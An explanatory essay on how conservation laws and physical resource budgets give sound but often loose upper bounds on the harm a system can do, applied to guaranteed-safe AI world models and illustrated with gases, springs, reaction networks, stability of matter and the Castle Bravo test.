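# Conservation laws and physical resource budgets as limits on the harm a system can do

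## Microstates, coarse models and the idea of a physical cap

A physical cap is an upper limit on the harm a system can do, calculated from how much of some physical quantity, usually energy or mass, is available to it. The cap holds because a machine cannot use more energy or mass than it has, however it works inside. This matters particularly to people who want to prove that an AI system is safe. They will never have a complete description of the world the system acts on, so they have to reason from a simplified one, which can omit the details that lead to harm. Limits based on totals are more likely than most claims to hold despite those omissions, but they are often too high to be of much use.

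### A box of gas, described twice

A sealed one-litre box of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If we treat each molecule as a point, a full description needs three numbers for its position and three for its momentum, or roughly 1.5 × 10²³ numbers for the whole box. The complete set of positions and momenta is the box's microstate. Nobody has ever written one down, and engineers instead use a few coarse variables (volume, pressure, temperature and total energy). An enormous number of microstates share the same values of these variables.

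The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) describes three broad approaches to the subject. In the one that goes back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, every microstate has exactly one coarse description, so the pressure cannot change unless something about the molecules changes. Many microstates share the same coarse description, however, so the molecules can rearrange themselves endlessly without changing the pressure. Swapping the positions and momenta of two molecules, for example, changes nothing at human scale.

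Statistical mechanics, which connects microstates to coarse descriptions, is largely about what typical microstates do. When a partition is removed, a gas spreads through its container. The laws of motion also permit the gas to gather back into one half, as Loschmidt objected in 1876, but physicists can ignore this because it practically never happens. A machine is different because somebody chose its arrangement, perhaps with a purpose, so the fact that nearly all other arrangements of the same parts would be harmless does little to show that it is safe. A safety argument needs a statement that is true of every microstate consistent with the coarse description.

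### Conserved quantities and extensive quantities

Some coarse variables support statements of that kind because they are conserved, meaning that their totals change only by what crosses the system's boundary. Feynman, in the lecture *Conservation of Energy*, compared energy to a bishop that starts on a red square and is still on a red square after any number of moves, even if nobody knows what the moves were. His longer example is a child with 28 indestructible blocks, which his mother counts every evening. One day she finds only 26, but the window is open and the other two are outside. Another day there are 30, because a friend came to play and left some of his. Later, some blocks are hidden in a toy box she may not open and in bath water too dirty to see through. She weighs the box (each block adds three ounces) and measures the height of the water (each block raises it a quarter of an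 inch), and the hidden blocks plus the visible ones again add up to 28.

As with the blocks, anyone accounting for energy has to watch the boundary and have a formula for every form energy can take, such as heat, motion, chemical energy and nuclear energy. Feynman stressed that, unlike in the story, there are no blocks of energy, only the sum. The story is useful for limiting harm because the mother can be sure of a limit without knowing what the boy does all day. If the window is shut and no visitors come, she can be certain that he never builds a tower of 29 blocks.

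Being extensive is a separate property. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines an extensive quantity as one "whose magnitude is additive for subsystems" (*extensive quantity*, 2025). Two identical litres of air, for example, hold twice the energy of one. IUPAC's *intensive quantity* (2014) defines the opposite term, for quantities that do not depend on the size of the system.

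Energy is both extensive and conserved, but a quantity can have either property without the other. Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how large a range of microstates fits a given coarse description. The lecture notes *Fundamentals of statistical mechanics* list it as extensive, alongside energy, volume and particle number. But it is not conserved, because it rises as the gas spreads through its box even though nothing crosses the walls. The colour of the bishop's square never changes, so it is conserved, but it is not extensive because the colours of several squares do not add up to a total.

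Temperature is neither additive nor conserved. Pouring one litre of water at 20 °C into another gives two litres at 20 °C, not at 40. A sealed, perfectly insulated flask can heat up when two chemicals react inside it, although no heat has come in. Anyone who treated temperature as a budget would wrongly expect the flask to stay cool because nothing flows into it. They would avoid this mistake by budgeting energy instead, provided they counted the chemical energy at the start.

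### Guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is the area of AI research that uses such ideas most directly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for a family of approaches in which developers provide a quantitative guarantee about a system's behaviour rather than relying on testing alone. They object that testing finds failures but does not rule out undiscovered ones. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

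The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, at best a formal proof, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is. *Safety cases*, the structured arguments that developers make for a system's safety, can include such proofs, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the match between the verified model and the implemented system among the factors that determine a proof's quality.

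Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them, which means allowing for more outcomes than the world can really produce. Suppose a car's true stopping distance always falls between 35 and 50 metres. A model that allows anything from 30 to 60 metres is inaccurate, but if the car is provably safe across that wider range, it is also safe across the true one. A model that allowed only 38 to 45 metres would seem more precise but would allow false proofs of safety. In the formal version of the definition, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next, which leaves room for over-approximation.

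The world model needs only enough detail to express the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible models on a scale from 0 to 5, where level 4 consists of models formally verified as "sound abstractions" of fundamental physical laws. To get a coarse description of the future, one can either run the real system for a step and then discard the fine detail, or discard the detail first and run the coarse model for a step. The abstraction is sound if the second method allows every outcome the first can produce. A model that tracks only total energy is one of the simplest examples, since the total inside a box changes only by the energy that crosses its walls, whatever the contents do to one another.

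Richer abstractions are hard to construct. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants, describes sound abstractions of physical laws as still challenging to build, and adds that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. Britain's research agency ARIA is funding work on the problem through a £59 million programme, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. AI is making proofs easier to find, and Ammann concludes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as revised in May 2026, that trust then concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

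Conservation laws look attractive here because they are unusually good assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for discounting a proof when the world model might be mistaken. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. Conservation of energy has no known exception, so ε for that component is as close to zero as a world model is likely to get. It is still uncertain how much energy was in the system at the start and how much came in. Researchers dispute how far such physical guarantees can help with AI at all, and the answer depends heavily on which harms the specification has to exclude.

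### What a coarse model misses

Silver fulminate and silver cyanate contain the same four elements in the same proportions, but their carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms are bonded in a different order. Silver cyanate is a powder that carries an ordinary warning label, while silver fulminate is an explosive so sensitive that a falling feather can set off a small pile of it. A world model that recorded only the mass of each element in a warehouse, however precisely, would have identical entries for equal amounts of the two.

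Better scales would not help. Such a model could predict the warehouse's stock perfectly for years and still be useless for deciding whether to let anyone in with a trolley. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of the field, makes the general point that accurate predictions do not guarantee that a world model is safe. Adding more physics would not fully solve the problem either. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, since that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law alone.

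One can add a variable to the coarse model for each danger as it is discovered, such as one for explosives and another for poisons. This works against familiar types of accident, but less well against a capable adversary, who has every reason to look for a harmful arrangement that no variable tracks. Another approach is to learn the coarse model from data and measure how far it departs from the real dynamics. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) reports that this is already feasible in some settings.

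A conserved total can limit the harm a system can do, however its contents are arranged. Silver fulminate holds more chemical energy than the same weight of silver cyanate, so turning cyanate into fulminate inside a closed warehouse would take the extra energy from elsewhere in the building. A manager who knew only the total energy in the warehouse could not identify the dangerous shelf, or even tell whether there was one, but would know the size of the largest explosion the contents could fuel.

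The box of air makes the same point with numbers. The thermal motion of its molecules amounts to about 250 joules, roughly the energy of a five-kilogram hammer moving at ten metres a second. Suppose that by some absurd coincidence every molecule flew at the same wall at once. The blow would still carry no more than 250 joules, and to know this one does not need to know the odds of the coincidence. (How much work a machine could extract from the gas is a question about free energy, and the answer is usually a smaller number.)

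### A device with fifty kilojoules

A system's budget of a quantity is the amount it holds at the start plus the amount that can flow in. A cap is an upper bound on harm derived from a budget. The cap is sound if no possible microstate exceeds it, and loose if it is far above what really happens. The looseness ratio is the cap divided by the harm or energy release actually observed or achievable. A cap is either sound or not, and a sound cap is easy to find if it can be loose. For example, the Sun's energy output over a year is a sound but very loose cap on the damage a toaster can do with its own energy.

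Suppose a sealed device has no charging port and no other way of taking in energy. Its battery holds 50 kilojoules, roughly a smartphone's charge, and we assume this includes everything the device could release, by discharge or by fire. Nobody has inspected its software, which may be hostile. The device still cannot deliver 60 kilojoules of its own energy, because it cannot release more than it stored plus what it took in, which is 50 plus 0. This proof does not depend on any property of the software. Software verification is usually harder. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), even translating a plain-language requirement into logic tends to produce well-formed formulas that do not mean what the requirement meant.

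Fifty kilojoules is enough energy to lift a 70-kilogram person about 73 metres, and a fall from a small fraction of that height can kill. It could also bring 150 grams of water from room temperature to the boil, enough to cause a serious scald. The cap is sound, but it does not rule out injury. How loose it is depends on the type of injury. If the device's only moving part can strike with at most 500 joules, the looseness ratio for blows is 100. The ratio for heat is close to 1 if the device contains a heating element that can turn nearly the whole charge into heat.

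The usefulness of such a cap therefore depends on whether it is sound, how loose it is for the harms people fear, and whether it covers harm done through information. An overlooked charging port would invalidate the proof above. If the device had a radio, it could use a fraction of a joule to send a forged instruction that opens the gates of a dam. The flood's energy would come from the water behind the dam, which is not part of the 50 kilojoules.

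## When a total limits every arrangement

The proof that a sealed device with 50 kilojoules cannot deliver 60 takes one line, but it relies on four assumptions, and each of them fails for some real quantity or some real kind of harm. For a general quantity Q, they are:

1. Sum: the system's total of Q is the sum of what its parts hold.
2. Floor: each part's share has a known lower limit. For mass the limit is zero.
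3. Boundary: no Q enters the system, or somebody meters how much does.
4. Price: harm of size d uses at least an amount g(d) of Q, and g(d) rises as d rises.

Suppose a system starts with a stock Q₀ and has taken in an amount I by some later time. What it has given out by then is Q₀ + I minus what it still holds. What it still holds is the sum of its parts' shares, which cannot be less than the sum of their floors. If every floor is zero, the system has given out at most Q₀ + I. (If some floors are negative, the budget grows by their total size, because a part that can go down to −3 can supply three more units than one that stops at 0.) Harm of size d would have used at least g(d), so g(d) is also at most Q₀ + I. Because g is increasing, one can turn this round into a cap:

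harm ≤ g⁻¹(Q₀ + I)

Here g⁻¹ gives the largest harm possible with a given amount of Q. If breaking a window takes at least 5 joules, g(d) = 5d for d windows, and the 50-kilojoule device can break at most 10,000 of them.

The sum and the floor also limit how many parts can hold a large amount at once. If k parts hold at least q each, and no other part is below zero, then kq cannot exceed the total Q, so k is at most Q/q. This is Markov's inequality. In the litre of air, at most one molecule in ten can have ten times the average energy at any moment. In undisturbed air only about one in 700 million does, so the bound is extremely loose there, but it would still hold if someone had set the speed of every molecule individually.

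The counting bound applies to a single moment. Over an hour, a few energetic molecules could pass their energy on until every molecule in the box had been energetic at some point. The total limits the number of harms over time only if each harm uses up its share. A fixed amount of catalyst, for example, doesn't limit the number of reactions in this way, because the catalyst isn't used up.

Neither argument depends on the microstate, because the inequalities hold for every way of dividing the total among the parts. Applying the cap requires only the starting stock, a meter reading and the function g.

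### A mass on a spring

A conserved total can also limit how a system moves, without anyone having to follow the motion. Steve Omohundro, who argues for building AI infrastructure that comes with mathematical proofs of safety, gives the example of a harmonic oscillator, such as a mass on a spring. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where m is the mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. Suppose the mass is 2 kilograms and the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, and somebody pulls the mass out by 10 centimetres and lets go. The energy is then 1 joule. Both terms are squares, so neither can fall below zero, and therefore neither can rise above 1 joule. It follows that the mass never gets more than 10 centimetres from its resting point and never moves faster than 1 metre per second. This will still be true in a hundred years. Friction would only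 remove energy, so the limits survive that too. They are not loose either, since without friction the mass reaches both of them on every swing.

Simulation is a worse way to get this result. The simplest approach, Euler's method, moves the mass forward in small steps, using its current position and speed to calculate the next. For this spring, with steps of a hundredth of a second, every step multiplies the computed energy by 1.01. After ten simulated seconds, that energy is about 21,000 times too large and the mass is swinging more than 14 metres each way. Better methods avoid most of this error, but a simulation still covers only the starting point and length of time chosen for it.

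Calculating with intervals that are certain to contain the true values makes a simulation rigorous. Omohundro points out that these intervals can become far too wide. If x lies between 0 and 1, naive interval arithmetic treats the two x's in x − x as unrelated and puts the result between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. It can make the same mistake with the spring by allowing the mass to be at full stretch and full speed simultaneously, which would take 2 joules when only 1 is available.

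### Reactions that run at unknown speeds

Chemists use conserved totals in the same way for mixtures whose behaviour is much harder to predict. Feliu and Wiuf (2011), in *Variable elimination in chemical reaction networks with mass action kinetics*, introduce their method with five substances and four reactions:

A + 2B → D
D → A + C
C + D → E
E → A + B

Each reaction uses up one unit of A, D or E and produces one unit of A, D or E, so the total A + D + E never changes. If the mixture starts with 2 units of A, 10 units of B and nothing else, it can never contain more than 2 units of D.

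To get a general rule, give each substance a weight y_i of zero or more, chosen so that no reaction changes the weighted total y·x, where x lists the amounts present. No single term of a sum of non-negative terms can exceed the whole, so

x_i ≤ y·x(0) / y_i

for every substance with a weight above zero. The reaction rates do not appear anywhere. This is valuable in biology, where researchers often cannot measure the rates and the rates differ from cell to cell. Angeli, De Leenheer and Sontag, in *A Petri net approach to the study of persistence in chemical reaction networks*, do not even assume the usual law that a reaction's speed is proportional to the concentrations of its ingredients. Feliu and Wiuf also mention a network that gains an extra conserved total when its three rate constants are equal. A cap based on that total would be fragile, since warming the mixture could speed up one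 reaction more than the others and invalidate it.

In the five-substance example B and C have weight zero, so the rule gives no limit for them. But a cap does not strictly need a conserved quantity. Consider the total B + 2C + 2D + E. The first two reactions leave it unchanged, the third lowers it by 3 and the fourth leaves it unchanged, so it can fall but never rise. It starts at 10, and C can therefore never exceed 5. (As written, the reactions lose material in every cycle. A real version would have a by-product that the list leaves out.)

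Computer scientists use the same algebra to prove properties of software. A Petri net is a diagram of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens in others. In a model of a parallel program, the tokens might stand for messages or free slots in memory. If places stand for substances and transitions for reactions, the weighted totals above are what the Petri-net literature calls place invariants. *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets* (Memmi, 2025) gives the same upper bound on the number of tokens in a place, including when the weighted total may fall. If several sets of weights are available, one can use whichever gives the lowest cap.

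The price assumption also has a counterpart here. A transition can never happen if the tokens it needs have a greater weighted total than the net had at the start. An engineer who models a disaster as a transition may therefore be able to rule it out by comparing these two totals.

This takes little computation because the weights come from the structure of the net, so there is no need to explore its possible states, which may be astronomically many. *Computing Parameterized Invariants of Parameterized Petri Nets* (2021) states the principle that if every state that satisfies the invariants is safe, then every state the system can reach is safe. But the invariants may allow an unsafe state that the system never reaches, and then the proof fails even though the system is safe.

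All these bounds need weights that are zero or positive. Memmi explains that if one place has a negative weight, the invariant fixes only a difference, and the two sides of that difference could grow together without limit.

### Charge can be negative

A system's net electric charge does not limit the electrical harm it can do, because positive and negative charges cancel in the total. This is true even though charge adds up over parts and no experiment has found a violation of its conservation. The protons in one gram of hydrogen carry about 96,500 coulombs of positive charge, and its electrons carry the same amount of negative charge. The net charge is zero, so budgeting charge like mass would wrongly imply that the gram can do no electrical harm. If somebody could hold all the protons at one point and all the electrons at another a metre away, the two would attract each other with a force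 of about 8 × 10¹⁹ newtons, more than one and a half times the weight of the Earth's atmosphere. In a similar example from The Feynman Lectures on Physics, two people at arm's length, each with one per cent more electrons than protons, would repel each other with enough force to lift a weight equal to that of the entire Earth.

The missing assumption is that no part of the system can hold a negative amount. Charge can be negative, so one part can hold −96,500 coulombs while another holds +96,500, and the total stays at zero. One remedy is to count protons and electrons separately, since neither number can be negative in ordinary matter. This gives a valid cap of 96,500 coulombs of each sign, but the cap is far too loose to be useful because nobody can come close to separating all the protons from the electrons.

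Energy sets a much tighter limit, because pulling opposite charges apart takes work. Suppose the positive and negative charges end up spread evenly over two thin spherical shells, each half a metre in radius, with their centres a metre apart. Separating all the charge in the gram this way would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ joules, the energy of 20,000 megatons of TNT. The device with 50 kilojoules could separate about 0.0024 coulombs, or one part in 40 million of the charge in the gram.

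The amount of charge that a given energy can keep apart depends on the geometry. A bank of large capacitors can separate tens of thousands of coulombs with 50 kilojoules, because the opposite charges are only nanometres apart. However, the capacitors can release no more than those 50 kilojoules when they discharge, so it is safer to cap the energy than the charge.

### The floor under energy

This remedy works only if energy itself has a lower bound, and in Newton's theory of gravity it does not. Two point masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r have a potential energy of −Gm₁m₂/r, where G is the gravitational constant. As r shrinks towards zero, this energy falls without limit, so the pair can transfer an unlimited amount of energy to nearby objects while the total stays the same.

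Mathematicians have shown that this can happen within the theory. John Baez's *Struggles with the Continuum* (2016) describes Xia's 1992 proof that five or more bodies can start in such a way that some fly off to infinity in a finite time. In that motion, a light body bounces back and forth between pairs of heavier ones infinitely many times, and the speed of the pairs grows without limit. Painlevé conjectured in 1895 that such motions exist and proved that three bodies are not enough. The four-body case was still open when Baez wrote, but *A general improbability result for non-collision singularities* (2026) refers to constructions with four bodies moving in a plane.

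Much of the remaining work aims to show that a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of producing one of these motions. That would be enough for astronomy, but not for a safety argument, because someone may choose the starting point deliberately.

The same worry applies to electricity, because opposite charges also attract more and more strongly as they approach. In a single atom quantum mechanics prevents a collapse: the more tightly one confines an electron near the nucleus, the faster it has to move, and the energy of that motion outweighs what the attraction releases. Matter in bulk is a harder problem. Lieb (2003), in *Quantum Mechanics, The Stability of Matter and Quantum Electrodynamics*, distinguishes two kinds of stability for a system of N electrons and K nuclei. Stability of the first kind means only that the lowest possible energy E₀ is finite. Stability of the second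 kind means that

E₀ ≥ −C(N + K)

for some constant C that does not depend on how many particles there are. A budget needs the second kind, because only then is there a fixed limit to how much each additional particle can release. Lieb's illustration is that knocking two stones together may produce a spark, but never an explosion comparable to the energy in each stone.

Dyson and Lenard proved stability of the second kind in 1967. Their proof depends on the Pauli exclusion principle, which forbids two electrons from occupying the same quantum state. Their value for C was about 10¹⁵ electronvolts per particle, although it takes under 14 electronvolts to pull a hydrogen atom apart. Straumann (2004) remarks in *The Role of the Exclusion Principle for Atoms to Stars* that even careful estimates lose about a factor of two per page, and the proof ran to 40 pages. Lieb and Thirring later found a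 shorter proof that lowered C to about 20 electronvolts.

The two constants make a good example of looseness. Suppose a gram of hydrogen starts as separate protons and electrons, at rest and far apart. With the constant from 1967, the most energy that could come out as they combine is about 2 × 10²⁰ joules. With the later one it is 3.9 megajoules. The actual figure, for ordinary hydrogen gas, is about 1.5 megajoules. Both caps are sound, but the looseness ratio fell from about 10¹⁴ to less than 3 because somebody found a better proof. The inputs are also very coarse. According to the survey *The Lieb-Thirring inequalities* (2020), the constant may depend only on the charge of the nuclei, so one needs to know what kinds of atoms are present and how many, but not how they are arranged. (The theorems treat nuclei as permanent points, so they do not cover nuclear reactions.)

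Without the exclusion principle, the energy of bulk matter would not be the sum of the energies of its parts. Dyson showed that if electrons did not obey the principle, the lowest energy of N particles would fall at least as fast as N to the power 7/5. Two lumps pushed together would then have a lower minimum energy than the same two lumps apart, and the difference would be released as heat and light. For lumps of about 10²³ particles, Straumann puts the energy at roughly 10³² rydbergs and compares it to a hydrogen bomb. His figure of a megaton is too high, because 10³² rydbergs is closer to 50 kilotons, but the lumps would be small, since less than a fifth of a gram of hydrogen contains 10²³ electrons.

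Gravity violates the sum assumption in the real world. Doubling a planet's mass at the same density roughly triples the energy that binds it together. This effect starts to dominate only in bodies about as big as Jupiter, so a world model of a warehouse can ignore it. Even for stars, general relativity sets a lower limit on energy that Newton's theory lacks. Straumann explains that the total energy of an object made of ordinary matter, including the energy of its mass, can never be negative. Squeezing the object further eventually produces a black hole, whose energy is positive.

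### A cap with a date on it

If energy can get in, the cap depends on time. Suppose the 50-kilojoule device has a solar panel that supplies at most 10 watts. After t seconds its budget is 50,000 + 10t joules, which doubles in about 83 minutes and reaches 315 megajoules after a year. The cap is still sound if the panel can't deliver more than 10 watts, but it is of little use unless it specifies a time. The same applies to the chemical networks. Chemists write an inflow as a reaction that starts from nothing, and every weighted total that includes the incoming substance rises for as long as the inflow continues.

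The boundary also has to enclose every store that the harm might draw on, such as the water behind a dam.

### Injury as a transfer of energy

The assumption that harm requires energy is about the victim as much as the system, and the best evidence for it comes from the study of accidents. In 1961 the psychologist James Gibson wrote that injuries to a living organism "can be produced only by some energy interchange", and he sorted them by the type of energy: mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. William Haddon, a physician who later became president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independently reached nearly the same view three months later. Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) compares energy to the microbe in an infectious disease. An injury requires energy, as a burn requires heat, but it can happen without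 the objects that earlier writers had blamed, such as loose boards and glass doors.

This type of claim suits a cap because it makes energy necessary for injury. Official definitions have adopted it. The World Health Organization's definition, as reproduced in *Developing a Fundamental Theoretical Definition for Athletic Injury*, describes injury as damage from acute exposure to more energy than the body can tolerate. The function g(d) has to represent roughly that tolerance.

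However, a designer can easily set g too high. It has to be the least energy that can cause the harm by any route. A blunt blow may need hundreds of joules to do serious damage, while a sharp knife can get through skin with a few. If the designer measured the threshold with a padded hammer and the machine later picked up a knife, the cap would be too high.

A large transfer of energy can also be harmless. Haddon gives the example of astronauts, whose bodies gain energy during launch and lose it again on the way down. For an 80-kilogram person in low orbit, this is about 2.4 billion joules, nearly 50,000 times the device's budget. They are unharmed because the transfer is slow enough to keep the forces on them tolerable. Haddon also credits Hugh De Haven, who studied survivors of falls of 50 to 150 feet, with showing that the conditions of an impact matter as well as its speed. Such cases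 make an energy cap looser but not unsound, because the cap requires only that injury cannot happen without energy.

Suffocation is a more serious problem. Haddon's own account includes drowning, carbon monoxide and cyanide, which he describes as interfering with the body's normal exchange of energy. Closing an air valve might take the same few joules whether the room behind it holds one person or fifty. Here g(d) does not rise with d, so inverting it gives no upper limit on the number of deaths.

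The energy of a dose of poison has little to do with how many people it can kill, and its mass is a much better budget. In frostbite, the body is injured by losing heat, and Haddon calls the missing heat a "negative agent". A tank of liquid nitrogen is dangerous because of how much heat it can absorb, so a limit on the energy it gives out does not address the danger.

People who record injuries face this problem too. The registry behind *Head Injury Prevalence in a Population of Injured Patients*, a study in Ghana, counts damage from intolerable levels of energy and also damage from a lack of air, water or heat. A safety specification that relies on an energy cap needs a similar addition. For each harm caused by taking something away, the designer has to budget another quantity or rule out the harm by some other argument.

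### Energy balance in a learned world model

A verifier can prove a cap only if the world model's own predictions keep energy and mass in balance. A neural network trained on data is not guaranteed to do this. Ghosh (2026) argues in *Reduced-Order Models* that a model of a critical physical system should count as grounded only if nobody can make it predict a violation of energy or mass balance, however realistic its output looks. He says current video-generating world models fail this standard.

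A learned model that loses energy is more dangerous than one that gains it. Suppose a model of the 50-kilojoule device adds 0.1 per cent to its energy at every step. After 10,000 steps it predicts about 22,000 times too much energy, and the verifier cannot prove a true cap. If the model instead loses 0.1 per cent per step, it has only 18 kilojoules left after 1,000 steps. The verifier can then "prove" that the device is no longer able to deliver 20 kilojoules, when a real device that had been sitting idle could still deliver 50, and somebody relying on that proof could get hurt.

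Developers often train a model to respect physics by adding a penalty for violations. This makes violations smaller on data that resemble the training set, but a cap has to hold for every input. Ghosh argues that building conservation into the model's structure is much more trustworthy. For a set of water tanks, for example, the network could predict the flow between each pair of tanks, and fixed code could then subtract each flow from the source tank and add it to the receiving tank. The total amount of water would stay the same, apart from rounding, whatever the network had learned.

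The code would also have to stop the network from taking out more water than a tank contains. Otherwise the model could start with 100 litres and predict −40 in one tank and 140 in another, the same problem that arises with charge.

Ghosh's preferred examples are reduced-order models, which engineers make by compressing a detailed physical description into a few numbers. One that helped run the cooling of a data centre summarised readings from about 100 temperature sensors in ten numbers or fewer. It came with an advance estimate of its error, which was a few per cent within the range of conditions it had data for. Outside that range, its predictions were good for only tens of seconds. A cap from a conserved total has no such time limit, provided that somebody keeps metering the inflow. A reduced-order model does not automatically satisfy every conservation law, so its designer has to choose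 to preserve the balance.

Ghosh writes that combining the flexibility of a learned model with a balance it cannot violate is still an open problem. In the meantime, he suggests letting a learned model propose actions and a simpler, verified model approve or veto them. For an energy cap, the verified model could be very simple, since it would need to track only the stored energy, the inflow and the energy needed to cause the harm.

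## Energy: which stores count, and how far the cap lies above real damage

A model that tracks stored energy needs a starting figure, which depends on which stores the modeller counts. A store is a form that energy takes inside an object, such as heat, chemical bonds or the binding of atomic nuclei. A kilogram of hot water holds several, and its nuclear store is nearly 500 million times as large as its heat. Counting every store gives a cap that is sound but often far too high. Leaving one out lowers the cap, but the cap fails if that store's energy is ever released.

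### One kilogram, several caps

The table lists how much energy a kilogram of a suitable material can release in different ways. By convention, a tonne of TNT equals 4.184 billion joules.

| What the kilogram does | Energy released | Same energy in TNT | What rules out more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns entirely into energy (any material) | 9 × 10¹⁶ J | 21 megatons | Conservation of energy |
| Rearranges its protons and neutrons into iron (hydrogen) | 8 × 10¹⁴ J | 190 kilotons | Conservation of energy and of baryon number |
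| Fissions completely (uranium-235) | 8 × 10¹³ J | 20 kilotons | Barriers to further nuclear reactions |
| Burns in air (petrol) | 46 MJ | 11 kg | Barriers to all nuclear reactions |
| Burns in air (fat) | 37 MJ | 9 kg | Barriers to all nuclear reactions |
| Detonates (TNT) | 4.2 MJ | 1 kg | The same barriers, and too little time for air to mix in |
| Cools from 100 °C to 20 °C (water) | 0.33 MJ | 80 g | Barriers to chemical and nuclear reactions |

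Petrol and fat need oxygen from the air to burn. A kilogram of petrol uses up the oxygen in about 15 kilograms of air, so the 46 megajoules come from the petrol and the air together. In a full, sealed tank, almost none of the petrol can burn. TNT carries its own oxygen, but not enough to burn completely. If it burns slowly in open air, it releases about 15 megajoules per kilogram, more than three times what it releases when it detonates. The figure for explosions is therefore too low to serve as a cap on fire damage from a store of TNT.

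The figure for heat depends on the temperature of the surroundings. Water at 100 °C can release 0.33 megajoules per kilogram in a room at 20 °C and less in a sauna. A machine could turn only a small part of that heat into work.

### Laws and barriers

Releasing a kilogram's entire rest mass as energy would mean destroying its protons and neutrons. Physicists count each proton or neutron as +1 and each of their antiparticles as −1, and call the total the baryon number. No experiment has ever detected a change in this total, so a kilogram of ordinary matter must keep the same number of protons and neutrons unless antimatter is added.

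It can still lose some mass, because protons and neutrons weigh slightly less in some nuclei than in others. They weigh least in iron-56. The most that a lump of matter can release is therefore

E ≤ (M − N·m) c²

where M is its mass, N is its number of protons and neutrons, m is one fifty-sixth of the mass of an iron-56 atom and c is the speed of light. Hydrogen has the most to lose, and for hydrogen the bound comes to 0.9 per cent of the rest mass. Conservation of baryon number thus excludes more than 99 per cent of the 21 megatons for every ordinary material.

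Some theories predict that protons decay, very rarely. For the type of decay that experimenters have searched for most thoroughly, the average lifetime is above 10³⁴ years. With that lifetime, a kilogram of matter would lose fewer than one proton in ten million years, so a world model can ignore proton decay.

The same formula gives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ joules for a kilogram of uranium-235 and 1.6 × 10¹⁴ joules for a kilogram of water. Judged by conservation laws alone, water is therefore more dangerous than the same weight of bomb fuel. Water is harmless in practice because its nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they almost never get close enough to fuse. This repulsion is a barrier, which means that something has to supply a certain amount of energy before the store can release its own. Every cap in the table from complete fission downwards depends on barriers.

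A barrier's effect depends on how the matter is arranged, which a coarse model leaves out. In 1956 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues saw nuclei fuse in liquid hydrogen at about −250 °C, where the barrier should have made fusion practically impossible. Muons, which are heavy relatives of the electron, had bound pairs of hydrogen nuclei so tightly that they fused without heating. A proof that cold hydrogen cannot fuse would therefore have been wrong. Muons themselves are no threat, since they decay in about two millionths of a second and take more energy to make than the fusions release.

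Uranium was a much more serious case. A chemist in 1937 could have capped the energy of a kilogram at about 5 megajoules, the heat released by burning it. Physicists knew that radioactive decay would release far more, but over billions of years, so leaving it out would have seemed reasonable. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split the nucleus. The chemist's cap was then too low by a factor of about 16 million, while the cap from rest mass, available since 1905, still held. A safety proof may have to rely on barriers, because otherwise it would have to count even a jug of water as a potential bomb. But it should list each barrier as an assumption, separately from the conservation laws.

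### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers predicted 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but it released 15. The usual explanation is that the designers counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel and treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as inert, although fast neutrons can split lithium-7 too and so produce extra fusion fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to a misjudgement of the lithium fuel. If this explanation is right, the prediction was too low because it left out a store of energy.

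The lithium-7 explanation appears to be false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield in modern Los Alamos calculations. They asked colleagues at Livermore, the other American weapons-design laboratory, for an independent check, which gave similar results using Livermore's own codes. The story was plausible because the accepted probability that a fast neutron would produce tritium from lithium-7 rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the forecast had some other flaw, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they think the real reason may never be known.

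Adding lithium-7 to the inventory would therefore not have corrected the forecast. A cap would still have held, because it does not depend on knowing which reactions take place. The device weighed about 10.7 tonnes, and 0.9 per cent of that mass is equivalent to about 2,000 megatons, so the looseness ratio is about 140. Nobody could have planned a test around 2,000 megatons, because they would have had to clear a large part of the Pacific.

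The planners had a more practical limit, a maximum possible yield that the designers had worked out at their request. The designers did not expect this yield but wanted safety planning to allow for it. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, found that the scientists thought it could be as high as 15 megatons. The task force's policy was to protect people against the maximum yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, set the distances for aircraft using his own upper limit, which was above 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet think that this may have prevented deaths on the day. Neither limit was a cap in the strict sense, because both relied on expert judgement of how far the calculations could be wrong, but both were far more useful than the figure of 2,000 megatons.

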